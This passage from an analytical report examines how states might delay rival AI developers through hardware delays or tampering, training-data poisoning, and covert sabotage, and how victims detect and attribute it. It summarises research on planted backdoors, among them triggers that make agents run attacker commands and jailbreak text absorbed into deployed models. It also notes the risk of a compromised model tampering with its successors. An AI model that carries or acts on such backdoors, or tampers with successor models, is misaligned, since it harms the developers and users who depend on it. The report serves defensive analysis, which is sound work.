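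China's mildest option is to delay deliveries, through customs inspections or production problems, without tampering with the equipment. Gladstone AI expects waiting times for Chinese generators and transformers to "lengthen mysteriously" if China diverts them to its own data centres. This is a forecast, and Gladstone AI gives no trade figures to show that it has happened. It would be very hard to confirm, because buyers already wait more than two years for some transformers. China has also restricted exports openly, as it did with rare earths in 2025, before suspending the broadest of those controls in November under a truce with the United States.

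Slower deliveries could matter more than any planted fault, though they would not affect a training run already under way. A developer doubling its capacity every seven months, the recent pace at the largest data centre, would always have about 18% less computing power than planned if each addition arrived two months late. This would slow all its experiments as well as its final training runs. The developer could buy elsewhere at a higher price, and over some years other countries would build more factories, so delays would become less effective the longer China used them.

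### How developers check their equipment

Acceptance testing catches machines that make frequent errors but often misses those that make rare ones. In the procedure that Ma and colleagues describe, the manufacturer tests the components, the server maker tests the assembled machine, and the data centre then tests it under heavy load. One of the tests is a short training run whose correct results the operator already knows. In a trial by Lei and colleagues, the vendor's own diagnostic tests took hours and identified only two of eight machines with confirmed faults. All eight had passed strict testing on arrival, so their faults were unusually hard to detect. In other measurements at ByteDance, the vendor's tests had a success rate of about 70%.

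Repeated testing helps because faults develop with age. Meta tests its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days during maintenance. It also runs much shorter tests alongside normal work, covering the fleet within days. A deliberately planted flaw would have to escape these tests too.

Firmware attestation can detect changes to a chip's built-in software. The manufacturer puts a secret key into the chip. When the machine starts, the chip computes a short code from its firmware and signs it with the key, and the operator compares that code with the one the manufacturer published. A mismatch reveals a change made in a warehouse or on an assembly line. The method cannot detect bad firmware that the manufacturer itself published, and it does not check whether the circuits calculate correctly.

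Duplicate computation can detect corrupted calculations, and its overhead has fallen a lot. Google used spare machines to look for corruption while training Gemini, and Ma and colleagues conclude that repeating calculations may be the best way to detect it reliably. Meta describes using spare machines to repeat randomly chosen training steps. If the results differ, engineers remove only the machines involved and the rest continue training. Lei and colleagues compare the calculations that training software already performs twice to save memory, and add checks of selected others. Their system found all eight faulty machines in a trial and slowed training by 0.86% in production. The protection proposed by Xia and colleagues adds between 1.65% and 6.76% overhead, measured on small models.

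These systems are meant to find accidental faults, but most would also catch planted ones, because they look for differences in results, whatever the cause. One of ByteDance's alarms, for example, turned out to come from a bug in the training software. They would miss a flaw that all the chips share, because every chip would give the same wrong answer. A developer can repeat some work on another company's accelerators, but chips of different designs round numbers slightly differently, so the answers never match exactly and a small error could pass as rounding. Large developers increasingly use several kinds of accelerator to avoid depending on one supplier, which also limits how much of their work one flawed design could spoil.

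### Years of preparation for a few days

A developer with modern checks would probably find a faulty accelerator within hours or days of its first serious error. It would take much longer to realise that the fault was deliberate. If there were only a few isolated cases, it might never find out, because it would return the chips to the manufacturer without investigating further. A cluster of identical faults would lead to a laboratory examination.

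Tampering is easy to deny at first for the same reason. It becomes harder to deny once someone looks inside the chip, because a malicious circuit or an added component is lasting physical evidence, and only a few companies and governments could have put it there. Slowing exports is the easiest form of interference to deny, because a late delivery breaks no law and leaves nothing to examine.

Tampering with accelerators takes a lot of effort for a small effect on a training run. A new accelerator takes several years to go from design to mass production, and the leading companies release a new generation about every year. If a state began to interfere with a design when it first saw itself falling behind, it would affect models several generations later, and only if the developer still bought that chip. Israel's sabotage of Hezbollah's communications, which killed dozens of people in September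 2024, shows how long even a simpler operation can take. Former Israeli agents told CBS that work on the booby-trapped walkie-talkies had begun about ten years earlier, and work on the pagers in 2022. Hezbollah bought more than 16,000 walkie-talkies and about 5,000 pagers, and tested them far less thoroughly than an AI company tests accelerators.

Intercepting a shipment takes much less preparation, but gives access to too few machines to delay a run by more than hours or days. The largest delay might come only if the saboteur were caught, because a developer that found a malicious flaw in one batch would have to distrust every accelerator from the same source. Removing a quarter of the site's accelerators a month into a 90-day run would delay it by about 20 days, as much as losing a quarter of the site's power.

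## Corruption of training data

Data poisoning means planting material in training data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A state can attempt it without entering the developer's network, by publishing text where the developer is likely to collect it. Researchers have repeatedly shown that a small amount of planted text can teach a model a narrow, hidden behaviour. There is much less evidence that poisoning can make a model worse in general, which is what a state needs to do to delay a rival.

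### Public and private data

Pretraining data comes largely from the public web, which anyone can add to. Banerjee and Aarne call poisoning this data a "spray and pray" operation, because the poisoner cannot control whether the planted text survives filtering, gets selected for training or has the intended effect.

Post-training data is mostly private, so a poisoner usually needs an insider or a compromised supplier. An insider is more likely to succeed because they can study the developer's filters. Banerjee and Aarne also think developers probably vet post-training data less strictly, because they expect poison to come from the web and may underestimate the risk from their own staff. User feedback is a partial exception, since outsiders can supply it and some developers train on it.

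The two kinds of data also differ in how much training a developer has to repeat. Poisoned web data is spread across months of pretraining, so the developer may have no clean checkpoint to return to. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues warn in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) that the developer may have to retrain from scratch. Poisoned post-training data affects only the last stage, so the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat that stage, which would take two to four weeks at the K2 Team's or Reflection AI's pace.

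### Planting a hidden behaviour

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest published experiment on poisoned pretraining. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data to create a backdoor that made the model write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared in its input. One hundred documents were not enough, but with 250 the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a model with 13 billion weights, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

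If a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, whatever the model's size, larger models are easier targets, because their developers collect text from more places while the poisoner needs no more documents. Earlier studies assumed that a poisoner must control a fixed share of the data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison.

Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor, but they did not test whether one would survive post-training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They pretrained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and then used clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command that would let an attacker take over the machine. Hu and colleagues gave each agent 32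 attempts at every task and counted the tasks on which it ran the command at least once. With the more effective of two trigger types, this happened on 13% of tasks for the smallest model (0.6 billion weights), 52% for the middle one (1.7 billion) and 93% for the largest (4 billion). With the other type, the largest model reached about 10%. When they cut the poison for that weaker trigger to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the data, the figure fell to 1.4% in a single run.

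Larger models also tend to learn harmful or biased behaviour from poisoned data faster during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) found this general pattern across 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights, fine-tuned on sets of 5,000 examples of which up to 2% were poisoned. For backdoors in particular the evidence was suggestive but inconclusive, and Google's Gemma 2 series showed the opposite trend. Reinforcement learning is vulnerable too. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and Zhu, 2026) found that poisoning less than 2% of the training set was enough to plant a trigger that worsened results on safety tests by an average of 73%.

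Some planted behaviours fade during post-training. Graf and colleagues trained models with up to 1.3 billion weights on text that favoured one company over a competitor. After pretraining, the largest model chose the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After post-training on clean data, the difference fell to under 3 points, though smaller models kept more of the bias. In contrast, Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. One possible reason is that ordinary post-training examples draw on a model's general preferences and so can correct them, but never contain the backdoor's trigger and so leave the backdoor intact.

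For a saboteur, the most important result in these studies is that the poisoned models were as capable as clean ones. On general benchmarks, Hu and colleagues' largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean model 58.3%. Guo and colleagues found no loss on ordinary tasks. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023), an early study that needed only about 100 poisoned examples, also reports unchanged accuracy on normal tests. The researchers treat this as a sign of success, since a backdoor has to leave ability intact to stay hidden. The experiments therefore do not prove that poisoning cannot lower ability. But they also give no support to the idea that 250 documents could set a frontier developer back, because a model that writes gibberish after one obscure phrase is as good as a clean one for nearly every user.

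### DeepSeek R1 and other cases outside the laboratory

The best-known case of a poisoned commercial model is DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. A pseudonymous researcher, Pliny the Liberator, had published jailbreaks (prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules) in a public code repository. *Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) reports that a prompt referring to this work made R1 drop its refusals even without internet access, and concludes that DeepSeek had trained the model on the repository.

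Banerjee and Aarne present Pliny's jailbreak of DeepSeek's R1 as a successful poisoning attack by one person, but the only evidence is one prompt that worked. Nobody outside DeepSeek has shown what was in R1's training data. The prompt might also have worked without any poison, because R1 was exceptionally easy to jailbreak. *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025) reports that every attempt in one set of tests succeeded. When Pliny produced a similar result with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max, a security researcher quoted by The Stack attributed it to the model's search tool, which had fetched the planted text while the model was answering. Banerjee had written earlier that he knew of no evidence that Pliny was deliberately poisoning public repositories.

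Banerjee considers Grok 4, from the American company xAI, a case of accidental poisoning. xAI trained the model on posts from the social network X, where Pliny's jailbreaks were so common that a short reference to Pliny was enough to switch off the model's safeguards. If he is right, public text can unintentionally create a working backdoor in a frontier model. In the reports on R1 and Grok 4, the models stopped refusing requests but kept their abilities.

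Russia's Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that have published millions of articles, is the clearest possible case of a state flooding the web with text for AI models. Banerjee found no good evidence that these articles had entered training data and changed a model. In a preliminary study that he cites, only 5% of chatbot answers repeated disinformation, and references to the network appeared almost only on subjects with few reliable sources. Chatbots with a search tool can find such pages without having been trained on them. The network's apparent purpose is to spread Russian views, which works best through a capable and popular model.

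### Making the whole model worse

One group has openly tried to damage models in general with Poison Fountain, a tool launched in January 2026 that feeds faulty text and code to the programs that collect training data. Futurism repeats a claim that the group's members work for major American AI companies. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a search of public datasets for the output of Poison Fountain and two similar tools. The search found 564 documents in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers use, and one in FineWeb, a cleaned dataset made from it. The FineWeb document dates from early 2025, before Poison Fountain existed. These amounts are tiny, but the search covered only sources that activists had disclosed, so it would have missed a secret campaign.

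The best measurements of general damage come from Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*. They corrupted a known share of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a clean twin on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text. The damage roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C × εᵃ

Δ is the relative increase in perplexity, ε is the poisoned share of the data, and C and a are constants fitted to the results. The exponent a determines how quickly the damage shrinks as the poisoned share falls. If poisoning 1% of the data raises perplexity by 1%, then poisoning 0.01% would raise it by 0.1% when a is 0.5, 0.01% when a is 1, and 0.0001% when a is 2.

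Halder and colleagues prove that under standard smoothness assumptions the exponent a should be 2, which would make small amounts of poison almost harmless. However, their models showed exponents that were not whole numbers. They explain this with a theory in which models learn partly from rare examples. In some versions the exponent is below 1, so small amounts would do more harm than the standard theory predicts. Both C and a were higher in the larger models. A higher C means more damage at a given share of poison, but a higher exponent means the damage falls faster as the share shrinks, so the two changes have opposite effects at very small shares.

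Halder and colleagues point out that these experiments needed larger shares of poisoned data than backdoor studies use. The next table applies several shares to a dataset of 32 trillion tokens, the size of DeepSeek's. It assumes that each planted document has 1,680 tokens, the average in Souly and colleagues' study.

| Amount of poison | Tokens | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' models | 420,000 | 250 |
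| 0.01% of the data | 3.2 billion | 1.9 million |
| 0.1% of the data | 32 billion | 19 million |
| 1% of the data | 320 billion | 190 million |

If all of the Pravda network's millions of articles got into the dataset, they would make up a few hundredths of a percent of it. Even a 1% share might do little harm. If the planted text were merely useless, it would waste about 1% of the computation, or less than a day of a 90-day run. Misleading text would do more harm, but no published experiment has measured how much for a frontier model.

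The evidence on whether large models resist this kind of harm is old and limited. The 2023 study also tested whether teaching models to answer with random text would lower their performance on other tasks. Bowen and colleagues report that the largest model, with 11 billion weights, was less affected than two smaller ones. They also criticise the experiment for covering only three sizes and having no statistical analysis.

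Developers' ordinary data cleaning removes much of what a saboteur would plant. Graf and colleagues estimate that only about 0.13% of attempts to place text on other people's web pages would end in a training dataset. At that rate, a state could make the few hundred thousand attempts needed to plant 250 documents, but not the number needed to plant 190 million. Zhang and colleagues found that filters mostly check a document's form rather than its accuracy, so fluent falsehoods can get through. Deduplication, which removes near-identical documents, does little against a few hundred varied texts, but it prevents a saboteur from reaching 190 million by copying. Many developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it, and Graf and colleagues found that this removes planted gibberish.

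Poisoned data that gets through still has to escape the developer's tests. Developers commonly train small models on different mixtures of data and keep the mixture that works best, so a source that lowers performance tends to be dropped before the main run. But if the same poison runs through every mixture, all the small models will be slightly worse, the forecast they provide for the large model will already include the damage, and nobody will see a shortfall. An expert interviewed by Fortune (2025), discussing models that poison has made less helpful to particular groups, said that a model that is "just handicapped" is harder to detect than one that does not respond.

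A saboteur could target one subject with little published material, where a small amount of planted text would make up a larger share of the training data on it. The model might then be unreliable on that subject, but it would be just as good at everything else, including the AI research that keeps the developer ahead.

The damage would also be temporary. A developer that identified the bad source could leave it out of the next model, and meanwhile could reduce the effect on the current one by training it further on clean data. An insider who corrupted the post-training data could do more harm with fewer examples, because that data shapes the finished model directly. But developers test most often during post-training, and repeating it takes only weeks.

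### Poisoning one's own developers

A state that poisons text on the public web may also corrupt its own developers' models, since they can collect the same text. Pliny's jailbreaks appear to have affected both a Chinese model and an American one, though Pliny may not have been targeting either. A state could tell its own companies which pages to leave out, but any of them could leak the list, which would give the victim strong evidence of sabotage.

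Followers also learn from the leader's models, as Denain and Wu describe. A company that trains on the answers of a poisoned American model may copy some of its mistakes, even if it avoided the original text. The leader may also be better protected. Graf and colleagues expect the danger to be greatest for developers that publish their data sources and for those working in languages with little text online, where planted material can more easily make up a large share of the training data. Leading American companies keep what goes into their training data secret and work mostly in English.

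A state would also have to plant the text early, without knowing which companies would use it or how they would clean it. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator cite an estimate that planted text takes about six months to show up in a new model. If the state waited until it feared a particular training run, the developer would probably have collected its data already. The state could test only the released model. It could check for a backdoor by trying the trigger, but it could not measure a small general loss of ability.

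### When a developer suspects a backdoor

If the developer suspected a planted backdoor, it could delay a release more than a loss of capability would. A company can still sell a model that scores slightly below forecast while training a better one. A suspected backdoor is harder to accept because good scores don't rule it out. Banerjee and Aarne consider behavioural tests unlikely to find one. Methods that examine the weights directly are more promising but immature.

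The length of the delay would depend on how the developer responded. The estimates below assume 90 days of pretraining and two to four weeks of post-training. The estimate in the third row also assumes that running text through a model takes about a third of the computation needed to train on it.

| Response to a suspected backdoor | Added delay |
|---|---|
| Release the model and monitor it closely | Little or none |
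| Repeat post-training from the pretrained model | Two to four weeks |
| Run all the pretraining data through the model and look for misbehaviour | About a month |
| Clean the data and repeat the whole run | More than three months |

Banerjee suggests the check in the third row, which could reveal both a backdoor and its trigger. The check works only if the developer has kept a trustworthy copy of the data, and he doubts companies would do it by default, given the cost.

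A false alarm could cause the same delay. China's unproven accusation against Nvidia's H20 chip helped turn Chinese buyers away from it, and a rumour of poisoned data might similarly lead cautious customers, such as defence ministries, to wait. Innocent faults make such rumours believable. TechNadu's *DeepSeek AI Vulnerabilities Tied to Political Triggers* reports that the security company CrowdStrike found DeepSeek R1 wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics such as Tibet. The researchers thought this was more likely an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules, though it looked like a deliberate backdoor.

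Suspicion probably would not hold up a frontier model for long. A company in a close race would be tempted by the first row of the table, and it could limit the danger by confining the model to isolated systems and having software or people approve risky actions. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day in 2016, after users had taught it to produce racist abuse, but that harm was obvious to everyone. The published accounts of the R1 and Grok 4 cases mention no withdrawal. Banerjee also points out that a backdoor that responds to many situations will probably be found in testing, while one that responds only to an obscure phrase affects few users. A developer might decide to accept that risk.

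A state that wanted the delay would also have to make sure that someone found or heard about the backdoor. It would then lose the use of the backdoor and give investigators something to examine. An intelligence service that had planted a working backdoor in a rival's best model would more likely keep it for spying or for a war.

Suspicion of sabotage could do more harm as developers hand more of their research to their own models. In *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), which it describes as a rough research note, Forethought expects the danger to be greatest once AI matches human experts at AI research, because a compromised model could then tamper with its successors. A developer that took this seriously would hesitate to use a suspect model even internally, which would slow its research whether or not it released the model publicly.

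### Provenance records and data audits

A provenance record states where each piece of training data came from, when the developer collected it and what happened to it afterwards. Banerjee and Aarne recommend recording the address and date for web pages, and the model that wrote any artificial text, since a compromised model can pass on its faults through the text it generates. They also recommend storage that nobody can edit without detection, approval by several people for any change to a dataset, and closer checks on data from outside suppliers. With such records, a developer that found one poisoned document could find everything else from the same source and identify the models that had trained on it.

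Graf and colleagues propose using provenance before training as well. Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, or compare older and newer copies of a page and treat recent additions with suspicion. These measures don't require recognising the poison itself, which helps when the poisoned text is well written.

A data audit examines the training data directly, but Banerjee and Aarne show why backdoors are so difficult to find this way. Even a filter that caught 99.9% of poisoned text would fail against an attacker who planted a thousand times as much as necessary, which for Souly and colleagues' backdoor means 250,000 documents. The same filter would be an excellent defence against general degradation, because a saboteur would have to plant 190 billion documents to get 190 million past it. Banerjee and Aarne add that real filters also discard a lot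 of good text, which lowers the model's ability, so a developer who filtered too aggressively for fear of sabotage would cause some of the damage the saboteur intended. They know of no technique that detects certain newer kinds of poison, in which each example looks harmless by itself. They suggest that auditors start from a specific misbehaviour and search for the examples that taught it, because few kinds of misbehaviour would be catastrophic.

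Forethought thinks the best long-term protection is tamper-proof tracking of all training data combined with audits of the finished model, but suspects that frontier companies currently only audit the model. If so, a developer that began to suspect today that its data had been corrupted might be unable to determine what data its model was trained on.

### Easy to deny, but unlikely to cause delay

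A developer may never detect a well-made backdoor, and it could also miss a very small drop in the model's general ability. Poisoning enough data to cause a serious drop would be much easier to notice, both in the large amount of odd text and in the results of small trial models. Even then, the developer would probably first conclude that it had bought or collected bad data.

Poisoning public data is easier to deny than intrusion, power cuts or hardware tampering. Anyone can publish on the web, activists already poison data openly, and provenance records identify the page but not the person who wrote it. Using an insider to corrupt private data gives a state more control over the result but carries a higher risk of exposure.

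Data poisoning is a very weak way to delay a rival. Degrading a model's general performance through public data would probably delay a frontier developer by less than a day, and corrupting its post-training data by a few weeks. Only a suspected backdoor could plausibly delay it by months, and only if the developer chose to start again instead of releasing the model under supervision.

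## Telling sabotage from accident and naming the state behind it

After a training run goes badly, a developer may have to establish whether there was a fault, whether somebody caused it on purpose, and who that was. Answering one question may not help with the next. A blackout is obvious within seconds, but its cause may stay unknown for months, while a developer may never recognize a slight loss of ability in a finished model as a fault. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) distinguishes three corresponding errors. A victim can miss an attack, see an attack where there was none, or blame the wrong attacker. Iran made the first error when it blamed bad parts and poor engineering for the centrifuges that Stuxnet had broken.

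### What a fault reveals about its cause

Bayes' rule is the standard way to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. Applied to sabotage, it reads:

odds after the fault = odds before × (chance of the fault with a saboteur ÷ chance of the fault without one)

An ordinary crash barely changes the odds of sabotage. A cluster that crashes every few hours will crash today with or without a saboteur, so the fraction in brackets is close to 1.

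A fault that is rarer in normal runs is stronger evidence of sabotage. Suppose engineers initially put the chance of a saboteur in their run at 1 in 1,000. If one kind of unexplained fault occurs in 5% of normal weeks and would occur in 50% of weeks with an active saboteur, each week with the fault multiplies the odds of sabotage by ten.

| Weeks in a row with the fault | Probability of sabotage |
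|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 9% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 91% |

These figures are invented, and the starting figure would depend on politics. Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI while it is not yet central to weapons and the United States and China are not in an urgent race, but they consider it plausible that AI will become central to weapons soon. If engineers started from 1 in 100, they would reach 91% after three weeks.

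The table also assumes that accidental faults are independent, and often they are not. Repetition shows that the faults have a common cause, but that cause may be a single undiscovered bug that produces the same fault every week. Suppose the engineers put the chance of such a bug at 5%, and it would produce the fault as often as a saboteur would. After four bad weeks, the probability of sabotage is only 2%, and the probability of a bug is 98%.

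Repairs help to distinguish sabotage from accident. A bug usually disappears once engineers replace the faulty code or hardware, but a saboteur who still has access can bring the fault back. If a bug survives a thorough repair 2% of the time and a saboteur restores the fault 50% of the time, an initial 2% probability of sabotage rises to 33% when the fault first returns and to 93% when it returns again. Symantec suspects that fast16's makers restored their sabotage like this when their victims changed software versions.

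A long delay is difficult to pass off as bad luck, because a saboteur who relies on crashes has to cause hundreds of them and keep overcoming the repairs. A single hidden fault that lasts the whole run avoids this problem until someone finds it.

A single company may also see too few faults to suspect sabotage. Two developers that had two bad weeks each would put the probability of sabotage at 9%. If they shared their records and assumed that any sabotage was the work of one saboteur, they would put it at 91%, unless they used the same faulty software. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to set up a centre where AI developers and security agencies can share such information.

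### How investigators identify a state

Attribution usually starts with technical traces. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, Rid and Buchanan (2014) describe how investigators compare an intruder's code and servers with those from earlier operations, because hackers reuse both to save effort. Researchers concluded that the same people wrote Stuxnet and Duqu, a spying program, because the two programs shared important pieces of code that few people could have obtained. An intruder's working habits can also help. When American prosecutors charged five Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, they noted that the officers' systems ran during Shanghai business hours and switched off for lunch. But working hours and language are easy to fake, so investigators treat them as supporting evidence.

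The difficulty of an operation also narrows the list of suspects. Stuxnet's makers needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at Natanz and probably centrifuges of the same model for testing, which few governments could have obtained. A fault tailored to one AI developer's private software would suggest that the saboteur had long access to its network or help from an employee. A crude fault that any criminal could have caused would be much weaker evidence of who was responsible.

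Code rarely shows who ordered an operation, so governments use intercepted messages, informants and satellite images to find out. In 1998 American officials discovered a large spying campaign, which they called Moonlight Maze, against the Defense Department, NASA and other institutions. Investigators even studied old overhead images of suspect buildings to see whether anyone had recently installed communications equipment. They eventually attributed the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Rid and Buchanan conclude that only states have the resources to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. An AI company would have the records of its failed run, but it would probably need a government's help to name the culprit.

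A developer may not investigate far enough to identify the state responsible. Rid and Buchanan observe that victims spend more on attribution when the damage is greater, and often ignore an intrusion that seems to have done no harm. So a developer that loses only an afternoon of training time has little reason to call in an intelligence agency.

In some of the best-known cases, the United States has taken between a few weeks and several months to publicly blame a foreign government.

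| Operation | Came to light | US government's public accusation | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hack of the film studio Sony Pictures | November 2014 | North Korea, December 2014 | Under 4 weeks |
| Attack on Viasat's satellite network as Russia invaded Ukraine | February 2022 | Russia, May 2022 | About 11 weeks |
| Theft of the Democratic National Committee's emails | June 2016 | Russia, October 2016 | About 16 weeks |
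| NotPetya malware | June 2017 | Russia, February 2018 | About 33 weeks |

Some cases take much longer. Ukraine blamed Russia within days of the 2015 blackout, but American prosecutors did not bring charges until almost five years later. Governments may know who was responsible well before they announce it, so the delays in the table partly reflect political hesitation. At this pace, a developer whose 90-day run was sabotaged might finish a replacement run before anyone publicly named the state responsible.

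An accusation can still be useful at that point because it can interrupt the hackers' next operations. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking unit in February 2013, the activity it had described stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for almost 160.

### Denials that nobody believes

In 1948 the US National Security Council defined covert operations as those for which, if they are discovered, the government "can plausibly disclaim any responsibility". In *Grey is the new black*, Cormac and Aldrich (2018) argue that many famous operations never met this standard. American newspapers reported on preparations for the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba before it began. When Britain ran a secret war against Egyptian forces in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt knew who was running it and sent them a Christmas card.

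British officials of the time used more realistic terms. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove Britain's role and, ideally, nobody would suspect it. It was only "deniable" if there was real evidence of Britain's role but ministers could still deny it in Parliament or at the United Nations. By this standard, a little poisoned text on the public web could be untraceable, but repeated intrusions into a leading AI company during a tense race would be deniable at best.

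Cormac and Aldrich draw many of their examples from paramilitary operations, some of which involved tens of thousands of fighters and were much harder to hide than malware. As they acknowledge, the best-kept secrets are also missing from the historical record, which did not include Fast16 for two decades.

A denial can be useful even when the victim knows it is false, because it lets both sides avoid a wider conflict. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American ones. According to Winter-Levy (2019) in *Keeping the Adversary's Secrets Secret*, a review of Austin Carson's book *Secret Wars*, US intelligence knew this by early 1952 and reported that as many as 30,000 Russians were taking part. Arbitter (2020) recounts in *Book Review* that American officials then helped keep the Soviet secret. Carson attributes this to both governments' fear of public pressure to escalate.

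*Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) uses game theory to work out when a victim should keep quiet. If the victim knows who attacked but has no good way to hurt the attacker, an accusation only makes it look weak. In the model, the victim should stay silent when an empty accusation would harm it more than seeming to do nothing. This fits Syria's behaviour in 2007, when Israel bombed a nuclear facility Syria was building and Syria did not immediately acknowledge the attack.

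A victim that is unsure whether an accusation would hurt the attacker should make one if:

v > (C − n) / (g + C)

Here v is the victim's estimate of the probability that blame would hurt the attacker, C is the loss from blaming an attacker it cannot hurt, n is the loss from staying silent, and g is the gain from blaming an attacker it can hurt. If C is 6, n is 2 and g is 4, the victim should blame the attacker when v is above 40%. If public anger raises n to 4, the threshold falls to 20%. Edwards and colleagues think growing public pressure led the United States to blame Russia in 2016, although President Obama doubted that shaming Russia would work.

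The United States could hurt most states that might sabotage its AI companies, for example through sanctions, so the model suggests that it would usually accuse the saboteur. But the model has no separate term for the intelligence sources that an accusation might expose. An agency with a spy inside the saboteur's AI programme might prefer to say nothing to avoid losing that source.

### Few suspects, and how others can hide behind them

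A state that wanted to slow an American frontier developer would need advanced hackers and a strong reason to take the risk. China would be the first suspect, and Russia probably the second. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. If the victim were Chinese, suspicion would fall on the United States. A government can retaliate with tighter export controls or a secret cyberattack without courtroom proof, so a state could be punished for sabotage that nobody ever traced to it. Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy, argues that deterrence in cyberspace is possible because attackers can never be confident of staying hidden.

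Baliga and colleagues show, however, that when one country attacks more often, a victim with imperfect evidence becomes less likely to blame the others, which encourages them to attack too. Suppose China sabotages AI companies three times a year and Russia once. Without any other evidence, the chance that Russia was behind a given attack is 25%. If China's attacks rise to nine a year and Russia's stay at one, that chance falls to 10%.

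States have exploited this. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses, knowing that North Korea had a reputation for hacking. Alexander Wolitzky, one of Baliga's co-authors, told MIT News that if America always retaliated against Russia and China, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity to engage in cyberattacks".

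Investigators who accuse a state must judge both whether the fault was sabotage and who was responsible, and the uncertainties compound. If they are 91% sure that a fault was sabotage and, assuming it was, 80% sure that China did it, the probability that China sabotaged the run is about 73%.

### Can an anonymous act deter anyone?

A state that hides its role avoids punishment but also gives up much of its ability to threaten. This is a problem for MAIM, the theory that the threat of sabotage will deter states from bidding for AI dominance.

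Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* argues that MAIM lacks several features that made nuclear deterrence stable. A country under nuclear attack would know who had launched the missiles and where to aim in return, but a victim of AI-assisted sabotage might not, especially if the attacker's AI imitated another country's coding style.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. A state disables a rival's project because it sees the project as a threat, so it does not need to identify an attacker. They argue that the risk of sabotage can deter the developer even if no one can tell who carried it out.

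The two sides are partly talking about deterring different actors. Wildeford and Delaney are right that poor attribution makes saboteurs harder to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja want to deter the developer, which has a reason to hesitate if it expects someone to ruin its next run, even if it cannot identify the saboteur.

But the developer also has to believe that slowing down would make it safer. Suppose it faces a 40% risk of losing six months to sabotage if it races ahead, an expected loss of 2.4 months. If it would face the same risk after slowing down, the threat gives it no reason to slow down. If slowing down would cut the risk to 10%, the expected loss would fall by 1.8 months, to 0.6 months. The developer can learn from anonymous sabotage that racing is risky, but not whether a concession would reduce the risk, because it doesn't know whose demands to meet or whether the sabotage would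 then stop. If it mistakes the sabotage for an accident, it will buy better hardware instead of slowing down.

Hendrycks and Khoja recommend continuing talks about what each side would not tolerate, which would supply some of the missing information. They add that if talks fail, early acts of sabotage can serve as a message. Cormac and Aldrich's history suggests that such messages often get lost. British special forces raided Indonesian territory in the 1960s partly to deter the Indonesian government, but communication within the country's army was so poor that the raids did not have the intended effect. An AI company that logged a planted fault as a worn-out chip would also miss the message.

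Hendrycks and Khoja also defend ambiguity. American generals have indicated that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, but they haven't said exactly how devastating it would have to be, and no country seems eager to test this. That example is ambiguous only about the threshold, though, since everyone knows which country is making the threat.

A saboteur could deny the act in public but admit it privately to the rival government. Carson and Yarhi-Milo, in *Covert Communication*, cite President Nixon's secret bombing of Cambodia as a case of using covert force to convey intentions. A private admission could make the threat clear without forcing the victim into a public confrontation, but it would also identify the saboteur to the government most able to punish it. A state can therefore hide its role from the public and still deter its rival, but only if the rival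 knows who was responsible.

Better detection would not necessarily make the situation more stable. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if surveillance eventually makes covert sabotage impossible, states that still want to stop a rival would be left with only the threat of missile strikes.

### False blame

Governments have already blamed the wrong country for hacking in a crisis. In 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action against Iraq, hackers broke into American military networks, apparently from Abu Dhabi. According to Baliga and colleagues, investigators first blamed Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi. The hackers turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

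The same thing could happen after a serious failure at an AI company. In a crisis, officials would think sabotage more likely from the start, so they would need less evidence to conclude that it had happened. A common cooling fault that they would ignore in a quiet year might look like the start of an attack. Even at 91% confidence, about one accusation in eleven would be wrong. Wildeford and Delaney note that American policy in 2018 allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a wrong accusation could have very serious consequences.

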